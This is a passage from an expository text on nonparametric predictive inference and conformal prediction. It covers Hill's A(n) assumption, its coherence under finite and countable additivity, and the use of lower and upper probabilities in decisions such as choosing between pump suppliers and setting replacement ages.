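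If the score is the value itself, the regions are the gaps and the results are NPI's bounds. If the score is distance from the mean, the regions are rings around the centre of the data. For the nine waits, the innermost region runs from 30 to 31 minutes. The next has two pieces, from 26 to 30 and from 31 to 36.25, and the outermost contains every wait over 65. The conformal set from 10 to 53.75 minutes consists of the eight innermost regions, so its belief and plausibility are both 0.8. For conformal sets, then, the stated probability equals the guaranteed frequency.

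Other events can receive much wider bounds. Six of the ten rings contain waits both above and below 40 minutes, and only the outermost lies entirely above. The bounds on the probability of waiting more than 40 minutes are therefore 0.1 and 0.7, compared with 0.2 and 0.3 from the gaps. Distance from the mean works well for questions about typical waits but poorly for one-sided questions.

The paper's published version, Williams (2026), explicitly connects the framework to NPI. It also connects the framework to conformal predictive distributions, which give a whole distribution function instead of a set, and to Ryan Martin's work on belief and plausibility.

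### The maximum-entropy approximation

Some users need a single distribution instead of bounds. Williams proves that a distribution is compatible with the bounds exactly when it gives each region probability 1/(n + 1), so the compatible distributions differ only in how they spread probability within the regions. He chooses the one with the greatest entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is, and shows that it is flat within each region. When the score is the value itself, this is the same even spread that Bissiri, Holmes and Walker use.

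Spreading the probability evenly again requires a limited range. In his large-sample theorems, Williams uses the smallest and largest observations as the limits. For the nine waits, this would put a probability of 0.1 on exactly 12 minutes, 0.1 on exactly 65, and none on anything longer. This matters little with thousands of observations, but with nine it rules out the long waits that a manager may worry about most.

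The theorems assume independent draws from one continuous distribution. As n grows, the error in the estimated distribution function shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n. Because the flat pieces are narrow where observations are close together, the approximation also recovers shapes that a conformal set doesn't show. One simulation drew 100 values from a mixture of two normal distributions and scored them by their distance from the mean. The conformal sets included the region between the two peaks, but the approximation showed both peaks.

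### What happens when the assumed family is wrong

Williams simulated a forecaster who assumes the wrong distribution. Officials want to know the probability that a person exposed to a disease will need treatment within two days. The true times until treatment follow a log-normal distribution, under which this probability is about 0.44. The forecaster fits an exponential distribution, a standard choice for waiting times, and averages over its rate as in the clinic example. Williams drew 1,000 data sets for each sample size from 10 to 200.

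The exponential forecast gave a probability of 0.8 to 0.9 that treatment would not be necessary within two days, when the true probability was about 0.56. The error comes from the shape of the true distribution, in which half of the times are below 2.7 days but a few are so long that the mean is about 20 days. An exponential curve with that mean puts less than 0.1 of its probability below two days. The forecast got worse as the samples grew because more data brought the fitted curve closer to this one.

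The model-free bounds and the maximum-entropy approximation stayed close to the true probability on average. With the value as the score, the average bounds work out to 0.40 and 0.49 for samples of 10, and 0.437 and 0.442 for samples of 200. Another simulation, of the probability of lasting beyond each time from 0 to 100 days, showed the same contrast for samples of 10 and 100.

These are averages over many data sets, so they test only the marginal guarantee. With ten observations, the range from a single sample contains the true 0.44 only about 24% of the time. The comparison also uses only one family, the exponential, which was badly chosen. A forecaster who plotted the data, noticed the long tail and fitted a log-normal distribution would have done much better.

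### Martin's test for lower and upper probabilities

A prediction set has a clear standard to meet, since it should contain the next value as often as stated. Cella and Martin (2020), in *Strong validity, consonance, and conformal prediction*, ask what standard should apply to probabilities of arbitrary events. Their answer concerns events that a forecaster dismisses because the upper probability is low. For any event A fixed in advance, and any α, they require

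P(upper probability of A ≤ α, and A happens) ≤ α

They call this strong validity, and it must hold for every exchangeable distribution. It implies a matching limit on how often an event with a high lower probability fails to happen.

NPI passes this test for any interval, by a simple counting argument. For the interval "more than 40 minutes" and α = 0.3, the upper probability is 0.3 or less only if at most two of the nine past waits exceed 40. If the next wait also exceeds 40, at most three of all ten do. Because the waits are exchangeable, the last is equally likely to be any of the ten, so the chance that it is one of those three or fewer is at most 3/10.

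Cella and Martin suspect that no single predictive distribution can be strongly valid unless it depends on the unknown true distribution, though they have no proof. They also simulated 90% prediction intervals from the Dirichlet process, a flexible Bayesian method that mixes the observed values with a starting guess, in this case a normal distribution. They used 5,000 data sets per setting. With 20 observations, the intervals contained the next value 88% of the time for normal data but only 73% for data from the heavy-tailed Cauchy distribution. With 40 observations, the figures were 92% and 85%. The interval from the smallest to the largest of 20 values contains the next one 19/21, or 90.5%, of the time for either distribution.

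### Events chosen after the fact

The requirement to fix the event in advance matters. NPI gives an upper probability of 0.1 to a wait within half a minute of 28, because that interval lies inside the gap from 26 to 31. It gives the same upper probability to every short interval inside a gap. A forecaster who dismissed all events with an upper probability of 0.1 or less would therefore dismiss each of these intervals, including the one that contains the next wait.

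Cella and Martin therefore also consider a stricter condition, under which the event may depend on where the next value falls. They meet it by treating each candidate value's conformal p-value as its plausibility. The plausibility of an event is then the highest p-value of any candidate in it, and the belief in an event is 1 minus the plausibility of its opposite. Statisticians call this structure consonant because it corresponds to assigning mass to nested sets. If an event contains the next value, its plausibility is at least that value's p-value, which is rarely small. So the forecaster will rarely give low plausibility to an event that occurs, even if the event is chosen after the next value is known.

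With distance from the mean as the score, a wait of 28 minutes has a p-value of 0.9, so the one-minute interval around it has a plausibility of at least 0.9. The table shows the drawback of this protection.

| The next wait lasts | NPI | Masses on rings | Masses on nested sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| more than 40 minutes | 0.2 to 0.3 | 0.1 to 0.7 | 0 to 0.7 |
| more than 100 | 0 to 0.1 | 0 to 0.1 | 0 to 0.1 |
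| between 20 and 35 | 0.2 to 0.4 | 0.1 to 0.5 | 0.1 to 1 |
| between 12 and 65 | exactly 0.8 | 0.7 to 0.9 | 0.7 to 1 |

Cella and Martin show that NPI's bounds follow from their own construction if the nested sets are replaced by single gaps. They quote Coolen's view that NPI's bounds are probabilities given the data and also have good frequency properties. They agree that NPI is calibrated but find the calibration harder to extract. NPI gives every single value the same bounds, 0 and 1/(n + 1), so no value stands out as the most plausible. Which method is preferable depends on the use. A manager who chose a 40-minute target before seeing the data gains nothing from Cella and Martin's wider bounds, but an analyst who searches the data for surprising events needs the protection they give.

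Scores also work for data that have no natural order. Cella and Martin forecast points in two dimensions, using a score that measures how far a point lies from the middle of the data. They ran 1,000 simulations for each case to compare their 95% regions, calculated from 100 points, with those of a Bayesian who assumed a normal distribution.

| Data | Method | Share of next points covered | Average area |
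|---|---|---|---|
| normal | normal model | 0.947 | 16.57 |
| normal | conformal | 0.952 | 17.24 |
| heavy-tailed | normal model | 0.917 | 16.17 |
| heavy-tailed | conformal | 0.948 | 25.55 |

When the normal model was right, giving it up cost only about 4% in area. When it was wrong, its regions were too small.

### Using what we know about the next case

The clinic may know how many people are ahead of the next patient, but basic NPI cannot use this information, which statisticians call a covariate. It uses only the nine waits, so it gives the interval from 12 to 65 minutes a probability of 0.8 whether the waiting room is empty or full. The manager could use only past patients who faced a similar queue, but three such patients would leave four gaps with a probability of 1/4 each.

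Conformal prediction can use covariates because the score can include them. The exchangeable units are then pairs of a queue length and a wait. In split conformal prediction, a common version, the clinic fits a forecasting rule to some of its records and uses the others to measure the rule's errors. Suppose the rule predicts a wait of 10 minutes plus 6 for each person ahead, and it missed nine other patients' waits by 1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 7, 8, 9 and 13 minutes. For an error rate of 0.2, the limit is the eighth smallest miss, 9 minutes. The forecast is then 7 to 25 minutes for a patient with one person ahead, and 37 to 55 for a patient with six.

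The sets contain the next wait at least 80% of the time on average, even if the rule is poor. A poor rule makes larger errors, so its sets are wider.

Some researchers have extended the gap rule itself in this direction. Vovk (2020), in *Conformal predictive distributions*, traces the idea to Dempster, Hill and Coolen. *Nonparametric Predictive Distributions Based on Conformal Prediction* generalizes what it calls the Dempster–Hill procedure to regression, with forecasts that depend on covariates, and guarantees coverage for independent draws from one distribution. Cella and Martin warn that this guarantee concerns the distribution function. An interval's probability is the difference between two values of that function, and it can be far too small for an interval that contains the next value.

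### Dependence on the mix of cases

The 80% in the queue example is an average over all patients. If waits are harder to predict when the clinic is busy, the same 9 minutes on either side may be too wide for a patient with nobody ahead and too narrow for a patient with six people ahead.

*Conformal Prediction = Bayes?* proves that the prediction sets depend on the mix of cases. In its example, a covariate x lies between 0 and 1, and the value to forecast is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 + x. This relation is the same in two populations, but x is spread evenly in one and mostly low in the other, with an average of about 0.29. In both populations, the forecasting rule predicts 0, the correct mean, for every case.

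For an error rate of 0.1 and a large sample, the sets are −2.51 to 2.51 in the evenly spread population and −2.13 to 2.13 in the population with low x. Two people with the same x would therefore get different forecasts only because the other people in their records differ. In the evenly spread population, the set contains 99% of values when x is 0 but only 79% when x is 1. If a forecaster calibrates on the population with low x and applies the sets to the evenly spread one, they contain about 84% of values instead of 90%.

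This does not contradict the conformal guarantee, which gives a frequency only for cases exchangeable with the past ones. NPI depends on the mix of cases in the same way, since nine waits recorded mostly on quiet mornings give no reason to accept A(9) for a patient arriving on a busy evening.

*Conformal Prediction = Bayes?* recommends calibrating separately within groups of similar cases, or building the sets around a model of how the errors depend on x. Separate calibration needs a lot of data, because every group must have at least nine cases to give a finite limit at an error rate of 0.1. When conditions drift over time, there may be no fixed grouping that helps. *Beyond Conformal Predictors* notes that conformal prediction then loses its guarantees, and describes adaptive conformal inference, a method by Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès. This method widens the sets after a miss and narrows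 them after a success, which keeps the long-run error rate near its target without exchangeability.

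## Whether equal gap probabilities are coherent

A clinic that has seen nine waits and gives the next one a 1/10 probability of falling in each of the ten gaps is stating a belief about one patient, whereas a frequency guarantee describes many samples. The usual test for such beliefs is coherence, which requires that no combination of bets at the stated probabilities guarantees a loss for the person who states them.

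Hill himself proved in 1968 that, for any n, no countably additive model of exchangeable values without ties satisfies A(n) exactly. Whether A(n) is coherent therefore depends on whether coherence requires countable additivity.

### Countable and finite additivity

A probability is finitely additive if P(F or G) = P(F) + P(G) whenever F and G cannot both happen. It is countably additive if the rule also holds for infinite sequences of such events. *Dominating countably many forecasts* (2014) calls a probability "merely finitely additive" if it satisfies only the first rule.

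Suppose a lottery has one ticket for every whole number, and someone thinks all the tickets are equally likely to win. She cannot give each a positive probability, because even at 0.001 each, 1,001 tickets would add up to more than 1. So each ticket has probability 0. Under countable additivity the total would then be 0, although some ticket is certain to win. Finite additivity allows her belief, and also allows her to give the odd numbers a probability of 1/2.

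The chemist with the balance is in the same position if she considers every weight equally likely, without any limit. Each one-milligram interval then has probability 0.

De Finetti accepted only the rules of probability that he could prove from coherence, according to *The origins of de Finetti's critique of countable additivity* (2012). His principle covers any finite set of events Eᵢ, with stakes cᵢ that may be positive or negative:

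sup Σ cᵢ (P(Eᵢ) − 1(Eᵢ)) ≥ 0

Here 1(Eᵢ) is 1 if Eᵢ happens and 0 if it does not. The sum is what someone gains by selling tickets at her stated probabilities, and "sup" means the largest gain over all outcomes. If the largest gain were negative, she would lose whatever happened.

The lottery believer passes this test. She will give away any ticket for free, but a bettor who takes a million of them may still win nothing. If the bettor can take all of them, the believer is certain to pay out one euro. *Coherence of countably many bets* (2013) proves that under a betting system that allows this, prices are coherent if and only if they are countably additive.

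### Why no countably additive model works

The case of A(1) shows where the trouble comes from. Here the second wait is longer than the first with probability 1/2, whatever the first turns out to be. We can choose any threshold in advance, such as 40 minutes.

1. When the first wait exceeds 40 minutes, the second is longer still half of the time. "The first exceeds 40 and the second is longer" therefore has half the probability of "the first exceeds 40".
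2. By exchangeability, "the second exceeds 40 and the first is longer" has the same probability.
3. Without ties, these two events together make up "both exceed 40". So "both exceed 40" is exactly as probable as "the first exceeds 40".

The second wait must therefore exceed 40 minutes whenever the first does, except in cases with probability 0. The same holds for every other threshold, so each threshold has probability 0 of separating the two waits. Any two different numbers have a fraction between them, and the fractions can be listed in an infinite sequence. Under countable additivity, the probability that at least one of them separates the waits is therefore also 0. The waits must then be equal with probability 1, which contradicts the assumption of no ties. Since A(n) for a larger n implies A(1), the contradiction arises for every sample size.

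A forecaster whose probabilities are finitely but not countably additive avoids the contradiction in the same way as the lottery believer. She gives probability 0 to each particular fraction lying between the two waits, but probability 1 to some fraction lying between them.

She must therefore be certain, before seeing any data, that the first two waits will not fall on opposite sides of 40 minutes. If a quarter of waits exceed 40 minutes and waits are independent, 37.5% of pairs fall on opposite sides. Hardly anyone familiar with clinics could be certain that this won't happen.

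### Four ways around the theorem

Lane and Sudderth (1978), in *Diffuse Models for Sampling and Predictive Inference*, dropped the requirement of countable additivity and showed that finitely additive distributions with all of Hill's properties exist for every n.

The balance is an example with n = 1. Its readings have a standard deviation of 1 milligram, and the chemist considers all weights equally likely. After one reading x, her forecast for the second is a normal curve centred on x, so the second is higher than x with probability 1/2. In *On Finitely Additive Priors, Coherence, and Extended Admissibility*, Heath and Sudderth constructed finitely additive priors for problems like this, where changing the unknown quantity shifts the whole distribution.

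They also proved that probabilities are coherent in de Finetti's sense if and only if they follow from some finitely additive prior. The more familiar improper priors, whose total probability is infinite, do not always give coherent probabilities.

Another fix keeps countable additivity but satisfies A(n) only approximately. Suppose the chemist's prior for the weight is normal with a large but finite spread. The table shows the effect of increasing the spread.

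| Standard deviation of the prior | Probability that the second reading is higher, if the first lies one prior standard deviation above the centre | Probability that the first two readings fall on opposite sides of the centre |
|---|---|---|
| 1 mg | 0.34 | 0.33 |
| 10 mg | 0.47 | 0.045 |
| 100 mg | 0.497 | 0.0045 |

Each of these priors is an ordinary, countably additive probability distribution. Their limit satisfies A(1) exactly but is only finitely additive. Hill reports that his student Peter Lenk obtained A(n) as a limit of proper priors, using a flexible model for the unknown density.

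Hill's later models, which he called splitting processes, also satisfy A(n) for every n. The Dirichlet process, the flexible Bayesian method mentioned earlier, is a special type. Hill described the models as simple, while Coolen calls the process "rather complicated" and places it within finite additivity, as Hill's theorem requires. Hill also showed that A(n) can arise from complicated mixtures of populations. For example, if a biologist sorts a sample of whales, porpoises and dolphins into m species, the assumption applies to the m groups instead of the individual animals.

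Another option is to give up exact exchangeability. The procedure that spreads each gap's probability evenly and adds new values one at a time satisfies A(n) at every step, has no ties and is countably additive. Hill's theorem then implies that its values cannot be exactly exchangeable, so they become exchangeable only in the limit.

In *Coherent and Continuous Inference*, Lane and Sudderth (1983) considered sampling models that vary continuously with the parameter, where either the possible parameters or the possible observations form a compact set, such as a closed interval. In these models, a coherent inference that varies continuously with the data must come from a proper, countably additive prior, so allowing priors that are only finitely additive adds no inferences of this kind. Hill's theorem implies that exact A(n) cannot be such an inference.

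### Conglomerability

A probability is conglomerable with respect to a division of the possibilities if the probability of every event lies between its smallest and largest conditional probabilities across the parts. For example, if the probability of rain is at least 0.6 on every weekday, it should be at least 0.6 when we do not know the weekday. Countably additive probabilities always satisfy this for countable divisions, because the overall probability is a weighted average of the conditional ones.

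The lottery shows how merely finitely additive probabilities can fail. Sort the tickets into groups of three, each with two odd numbers and one even number:

- 1, 3 and 2
- 5, 7 and 4
- 9, 11 and 6, and so on

Every whole number belongs to exactly one group. Each group has probability 0, but the finitely additive theory still allows conditional probabilities given such events, as *Dominating countably many forecasts* explains. If all tickets are equally likely, the probability of an odd number is 2/3 given any group, but the believer gives an odd number a probability of 1/2 before she knows the group.

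A bettor can exploit this by buying a ticket from her for 0.50 euros that pays one euro if the winning number is odd. The organiser then announces the group. Whichever group it is, she will now buy the ticket back for 0.67 euros, so the bettor makes 0.17 euros for certain. He makes only two trades, but the scheme works only because she has a price ready for each of infinitely many groups. The chemist's belief about the weight has the same flaw, since someone could sort the one-milligram stretches into similar groups.

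Stating a general rule such as A(n) amounts to quoting infinitely many prices, so defenders of finite additivity can't rely on the reply that nobody really does so.

### What Lane and Sudderth proved

*Conformal Prediction = Bayes?* cites Lane and Sudderth against A(n), saying they showed that any finitely additive law satisfying A(n) for every n fails conglomerability, which leaves the forecaster open to a sure loss. Hill, by contrast, says the two proved A(n) coherent in 1978 and predictively coherent in 1984.

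The abstract of the 1978 paper supports Hill. In it, Lane and Sudderth call his model natural and intuitive, say that finitely additive versions exist for all n, and do not mention a failure. For the theorem on conglomerability, *Conformal Prediction = Bayes?* cites a 1975 paper that is not in Hill's bibliography. It also cites the 1984 paper, "Coherent predictive inference", for the general criticism.

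The mathematical claims are nevertheless compatible, because they use different standards of coherence.

A(n) is coherent if a bettor may combine only finitely many bets. Lane and Sudderth's distributions are finitely additive, and de Finetti's principle requires only finite additivity.

A forecaster quotes prices for bets both before and after the data arrive. *Coherent Predictions are Strategic* (1985) gives the condition for avoiding a sure loss. Her earlier probabilities must be finitely additive and must equal the average of her later ones, weighted by the probabilities of the data. The averaging requirement applies to the possible values of the data she will see, but not to every other way of dividing the possibilities, such as the groups of tickets. She can therefore predict coherently from observed values and still fail conglomerability elsewhere.

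If the bettor may combine infinitely many bets, A(n) is incoherent as a complete set of beliefs about exchangeable values without ties. This follows from Hill's theorem and the result in *Coherence of countably many bets*.

*Conformal Prediction = Bayes?* attributes the problem to requiring one model to satisfy A(n) at every sample size. Hill's theorem is stronger, because the argument with two waits rules out even A(1) by itself. But the paper is right that assigning equal probabilities to the gaps is legitimate for a fixed set of observed values.

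### Coherence of the interval bounds

Once the nine waits are known, many countably additive distributions give each of the ten gaps a probability of 0.1. One example spreads the probability evenly within each gap, with the last gap ending at some maximum wait. Hill's theorem concerns a single model that would give equal gap probabilities for every data set the clinic might have collected, whereas NPI uses only the data set it did collect.

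Augustin and Coolen proved that the NPI bounds are totally monotone, which implies that they are coherent in Walley's sense. They also proved that the bounds are what Kurt Weichselberger called F-probability, meaning that they are the exact lowest and highest values over a non-empty set of ordinary probability distributions.

Such bounds prevent a sure loss. If someone uses them as Walley's buying and selling prices, each of her trades at least breaks even on average under every distribution in the set, so no combination of those trades can lose money in every outcome.

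Coolen limits the claim to static coherence, his term for coherence among bets placed at one moment. The clinic can still lose on average if it applies A(n) as a fixed rule. Suppose that after every first wait it quotes a probability of 1/2 that the second will be longer. A bettor who considers 40 minutes a typical wait bets on "longer" if the first wait was under 40 and on "shorter" if it was over 40. He wins half of his bets when both waits fall on the same side of 40 and all of them when they fall on opposite sides. If a quarter of all waits exceed 40 minutes, he wins about 69% of the time.

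No single bet is a sure win, so the rule passes the test of coherence, but it is a poor rule for anyone who knows roughly how long waits are. The problem shrinks as data accumulate. A bettor who knows the true median wait and bets on whether the next wait will exceed the median past wait can win 75% of the time after one observation, about 62% after nine and 54% after 99. This agrees with Hill's view that A(n) is most convincing as an approximation for large samples.

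### Conditioning and updating

With a single probability distribution, Bayes' theorem covers both partial information about the next patient, such as that she has already waited 20 minutes, and a completed observation on somebody else. When probabilities are intervals, Coolen treats responding to them as two different actions. He calls the first "conditioning" and the second "updating".

Conditioning gave the patient who has waited 20 minutes a probability between 0.29 and 0.5 of waiting more than 40. Updating adds a completed wait to the list and applies A(10). If the tenth patient waits 33 minutes, the probability that the eleventh waits more than 40 is between 2/11 and 3/11 (0.18 and 0.27).

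Conditioning on the tenth wait would give a useless answer here. Before the tenth patient arrives, NPI gives equal probability to the 55 orderings of the next two waits among the nine old ones. If we then learn that the tenth wait is between 32 and 34 minutes, the conditional probability that the eleventh exceeds 40 minutes can be anything from 0 to 1. This is because the equal probabilities do not determine where within its gap the tenth wait falls. They are consistent with a distribution in which it falls between 32 and 34 only when the eleventh wait exceeds 40 minutes, and with another in which it falls there only when the eleventh does not.

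The narrower bounds come from assuming A(10) once the value of 33 is known. The orderings alone do not imply this assumption, and the user can reject it if the new value makes exchangeability doubtful.

Augustin and Coolen proved consistency results for both actions. The clinic's bounds show what consistency under updating can mean. Before the tenth patient arrives, the eleventh has a probability between 0.2 and 0.3 of waiting more than 40 minutes. If the tenth wait exceeds 40, the bounds for the eleventh become 3/11 and 4/11, and otherwise they become 2/11 and 3/11. The tenth wait itself exceeds 40 with a probability between 0.2 and 0.3, which gives

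lowest average of the new lower bounds = 0.2 × 3/11 + 0.8 × 2/11 = 0.2

highest average of the new upper bounds = 0.3 × 4/11 + 0.7 × 3/11 = 0.3

These are the bounds the clinic started with. A bettor also cannot repeat the trick from the lottery, because a ticket on the eleventh wait costs him 0.30 today and the clinic will buy it back for at most 0.27 after the tenth wait.

### Bayesian or not, objective or not

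Heath and Sudderth's theorem is a reason to call A(n) Bayesian, since any coherent user behaves as if she had a finitely additive prior. Hill also derived A(n) from Bayes' theorem. Berti, Dreassi and colleagues (2023) go further in *Bayesian Predictive Inference Without a Prior*, where they argue that a Bayesian forecaster needs only a sequence of predictive distributions, which she can choose directly. On this view, the lack of a stated prior doesn't disqualify A(n) as Bayesian.

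But NPI does not supply such a sequence, because it fixes only the gap probabilities. Its post-data assumption also conflicts with Bayesian foundations, and it updates by extending the list, not by conditioning. Coolen says one could argue for the label because the bounds are so consistent, but he leans towards Hill's other description of A(n) as a frequentist procedure.

The case against calling equal gap probabilities coherent is stronger for NPI as people use it. The Bayesian justification applies to someone who held the matching beliefs before seeing the data, including certainty that the first two waits would fall on the same side of any threshold named in advance. People who use Coolen's method never state such beliefs.

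Coolen recommends NPI as objective input to decisions that remain subjective. This input consists of the bounds and the assumptions behind them. He lets readers decide whether NPI should be called "objective".

Coolen proposes two loose standards for objective inferences. They should not disagree with the empirical evidence, and they should treat outcomes identically if we cannot distinguish them using the available information. These standards can conflict when we use single probabilities. Coolen gives the example of a coin that has landed heads on 498 of 1,000 tosses. The observed frequency suggests a probability of 0.498 for heads, while the coin's symmetry suggests 0.5.

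NPI gives bounds of 0.4975 and 0.4985, which exclude 0.5. Most people would think 0.5 is a better forecast for a normal coin, because they know a lot about coins. NPI excludes this knowledge by design, so its bounds can be useful input without being the right final answer.

The claim of "objective input" is also weaker than it sounds, because a normal model with a stated prior implies a definite forecast for the nine waits too, and anyone can check the calculation. NPI differs in that its imprecision shows how much its assumptions leave undecided.

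### The problem of induction

Hill went much further in 1988, writing that A(n) arguably "constitutes the fundamental solution to the problem of induction". The philosopher David Hume formulated this problem in 1748: nobody can prove that past experience is a guide to the future without relying on past experience.

De Finetti asked what someone who judges a sequence exchangeable should predict, rather than trying to prove that the future resembles the past. He accepted that different people may legitimately disagree. Hill thought this had essentially settled the matter for yes-or-no trials and for a known, finite number of categories, and he offered A(n) as the answer for measurements.

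Hill could cite Bayesian, fiducial and frequentist arguments for equal gap probabilities, but they justify different things. The frequentist guarantee applies to the procedure before the data are observed, and the Bayesian proof requires finitely additive beliefs that few people hold.

The claim also fails as a reply to Hume, because A(n) assumes that the next value is exchangeable with the old ones, which is what a sceptic doubts. Someone who already thinks the next pump seal will be like the last five can use A(5) to divide her probability among the gaps, but it won't help her find out whether the factory has changed its rubber.

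By 1989 Hill's wording was a little more cautious. He called A(n) and its variant for ties "the best solution we now have", but added that coherence alone does not justify using them. The forecaster must also ask whether they fit what people already know about the situation.

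## Comparing options and deciding with interval forecasts

Suppose a plant buys pumps from two makers, X and Y. Five X pumps lasted 3, 5, 8, 9 and 12 months, and five Y pumps lasted 6, 10, 11, 14 and 15 months. The plant needs one more pump and wants to know the probability that the next Y pump would outlast the next X pump.

### Bounds for two groups

Under A(5), the next X pump has a 1/6 probability of failing in each of X's six gaps, and the same holds for the next Y pump and Y's gaps. *The ordering of future observations from multiple groups* (Coolen-Maturi, 2020) also assumes that the groups are independent, so that information about one doesn't help predict the other. Each of the 36 pairs of gaps then has probability 1/36. Independence would fail if both pumps ran in the same well, where grit could shorten both lives.

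For the lower probability, we place each gap's probability at the end that is worst for Y, which is the left end for Y gaps and the right end for X gaps. The Y pump then lasts 0, 6, 10, 11, 14 or 15 months, and the X pump lasts 3, 5, 8, 9 or 12 months or never fails. This gives 36 equally likely pairs. The Y pump outlasts the X pump in two pairs if it lasts 6 months, in four if it lasts 10 or 11, in five if it lasts 14 or 15, and in none if it lasts 0. The total is 20 pairs, so the lower probability is 20/36 ≈ 0.56.

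The upper probability instead places each X lifetime at the lower end of its interval and each Y lifetime at the upper end. A Y pump that never fails outlasts the X pump for all six possible X lifetimes, and an X pump that lasts 0 months fails before the Y pump for the other five Y lifetimes. Adding these 11 pairs to the earlier 20 gives an upper probability of 31/36 ≈ 0.86.

With n observations in one group, m in the other and N pairs that favour Y, the bounds are

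L = N / ((n+1)(m+1)) and U = (N + n + m + 1) / ((n+1)(m+1))

The observed share of pairs, here 20/25 = 0.8, always lies between the two bounds. An R package from Durham University calculates these bounds and the probability that one group out of several will produce the largest next value.

Wilcoxon's test, a standard way to compare two groups by ranks, uses the same 20 pairs. If the two makes were equally durable, all 252 ways of interleaving the ten lifetimes would be equally probable, and 19 of them would favour Y in at least 20 pairs. The p-value is therefore 19/252 ≈ 0.075. It measures how surprising the data would be if the makes were equally durable, not how likely the next Y pump is to last longer.

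Coolen (2020), in *Imprecise predictive inference based on low stochastic structure assumptions*, applies the bounds to 25 schizophrenic patients who had taken antipsychotic drugs. Hospital staff judged 10 of them still psychotic and 15 not. When each psychotic patient was paired with each non-psychotic one, an enzyme in the spinal fluid was more active in the psychotic patient in 130 of the 150 pairs. The probability that the enzyme will be more active in the next psychotic patient than in the next non-psychotic one is therefore between 0.74 and 0.89.

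Coolen also compares groups by their expected lifetimes, which requires assuming a maximum lifetime. The lower expected lifetime of a Y pump is 56/6 ≈ 9.3 months. If no pump can last more than 18 months, the upper expected lifetime of an X pump is (37 + 18)/6 ≈ 9.2 months, so Y is better by this measure however the probability is spread within the gaps between observed lifetimes. If the maximum is 24 months, X's upper value rises to about 10.2 months, which is above Y's lower value, so the comparison is inconclusive.

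Ordering three groups is harder because a larger Y makes X < Y more likely but Y < Z less likely. We therefore can't find the lower probability that X < Y < Z by putting Y's probability at one end of each gap. The other groups' observations divide each gap into segments, and Coolen-Maturi's method checks a position in every segment. In one of her examples, X has 12 observations, Z has 11 and Y has only two. The observed share of correctly ordered triples is 0.37, while the lower and upper probabilities are 0.09 and 0.48. Most of this imprecision comes from the small middle group, since each of Y's three gaps has probability 1/3.

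### When the bounds lie on both sides of a threshold

Suppose a Y pump costs 500 euros more than an X pump, and the plant gains 800 euros if the Y pump lasts longer. Buying Y pays on average if the probability that it lasts longer exceeds 500/800 = 0.625. This threshold lies between the bounds of 0.56 and 0.86, so the expected result ranges from a loss of 56 euros to a profit of 189 euros.

At some other prices the decision would be clear. If Y cost 400 euros more than X, the threshold would be 0.5, and the plant should buy Y because even the lower probability exceeds it. If Y cost 700 euros more, the threshold would be 0.875, and the plant should buy X.

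At 500 euros, the manager can conclude that the data do not settle the question, or she can add a decision rule. Under a cautious rule, she would compare the worst expected results and buy X to avoid the possible loss of 56 euros. Coolen's advice to base safety decisions on the lower probability that a system works is a rule of this kind. A rule that gives equal weight to the worst and best expected results favours Y, with an average gain of 67 euros. She could also test more pumps before deciding.

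Statisticians who want strong evidence can follow Coolen's suggestion and prefer a group only if its lower probability of producing the larger value exceeds a high threshold such as 0.9. Passing such a threshold takes a lot of data. With five pumps in each group, the lower probability for Y would be only 25/36 ≈ 0.69 even if every Y pump had outlasted every X pump. Two groups of equal size need at least 19 observations each to pass 0.9, 39 each to pass 0.95 and 199 each to pass 0.99, and more if their values overlap.

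*Nonparametric Predictive Inference for Asian options* proposes different rules for two kinds of trader choosing between contracts on oil products. A hedger, who wants to reduce risk, buys contract A only if its lower probability of paying out exceeds contract B's upper probability. A speculator buys A if either its lower or its upper probability is higher than B's. On 25 November 2019, the lower and upper probabilities were 0.69 and 0.70 for American crude oil and 0.68 and 0.69 for heating oil, so the speculator would buy crude and the hedger would wait. Three days later they were 0.70 and 0.71 for crude and 0.82 and 0.83 for heating oil, and both traders would buy heating oil.

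The speculator's rule doesn't always single out one contract. If one contract has lower and upper probabilities of 0.3 and 0.7 and the other has 0.4 and 0.6, the rule recommends both, because the first has the higher upper probability and the second has the higher lower probability.

### Is indecision a fault?

A common objection to lower and upper probabilities is that they can leave a decision open. The manager has to buy a pump, so a result that doesn't settle which one may seem useless.

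Coolen replies that the bounds are only an input to the decision. He would rather report every reasonable choice that fits the evidence than a single "optimal" one that depends on hidden assumptions. In the pump example, a manager given a single forecast of 0.7 would be led to buy Y without knowing that the recommendation depends on how the lifetimes are spread inside the gaps, about which the plant has no data.

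This reply is convincing for a statistician who advises someone else. It helps less when someone has to decide, or when a program must make thousands of decisions, because doing nothing is then also a choice. If the plant stays with X whenever the data are unclear, it is using the cautious rule without having justified it.

Caution also has a drawback that the reply does not address. Suppose the plant has tried five X pumps and one Y pump, and the Y pump outlasted them all. The lower probability that the next Y pump outlasts the next X pump is 5/12 ≈ 0.42. A plant that requires at least 0.5 would never buy a second Y pump, so it would never collect the data that could change its decision.

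### When to replace a working part

Age replacement is the practice of replacing a part at a fixed age even if it still works, because a planned replacement costs less than a breakdown. Suppose a planned replacement of the workshop's pump seal costs 100 euros and a failure costs 300. If the workshop replaces every seal at age T, its long-run cost per hour is the expected cost per seal divided by the expected hours of service per seal:

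cost per hour = [100 × S(T) + 300 × (1 − S(T))] / (expected hours of service up to T)

Here S(T) is the probability that a seal lasts beyond T. The upper survival function gives the highest S(T) and expected hours, and therefore the lowest cost. The lower survival function gives the highest cost. The five old seals lasted 140, 205, 230, 340 and 395 hours.

| Replace just before | Lowest cost per hour, euros | Highest cost per hour, euros |
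|---|---|---|
| 140 hours | 0.71 | 1.14 |
| 205 hours | 0.69 | 1.04 |
| 230 hours | 0.79 | 1.16 |
| 340 hours | 0.75 | 1.12 |
| 395 hours | 0.82 | 1.22 |

Replacing seals just before 205 hours has the best result in both columns, so a cautious manager and an optimistic one would both choose it. But the ranges overlap, and A(5) permits distributions under which replacement at 140 hours is cheaper. In one such distribution, failures in the first gap occur just before 140 hours and those in the second gap just after.

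Each planned replacement adds a right-censored lifetime to the record, because the seal was still working when it was removed. Coolen-Schrijner and Coolen (2004) built a method that recalculates the best replacement age as these records accumulate. Coolen, one of its inventors, reports that it did well against more established methods in extensive simulations. Simulated lifetimes are exchangeable by construction, but in a real workshop a new supplier or a faster machine can make the old lifetimes irrelevant.

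An adaptive policy also limits what the workshop can learn. If the workshop always replaces seals at 205 hours, it collects no new information about how they behave after that.

### Would the same test give the same result again?

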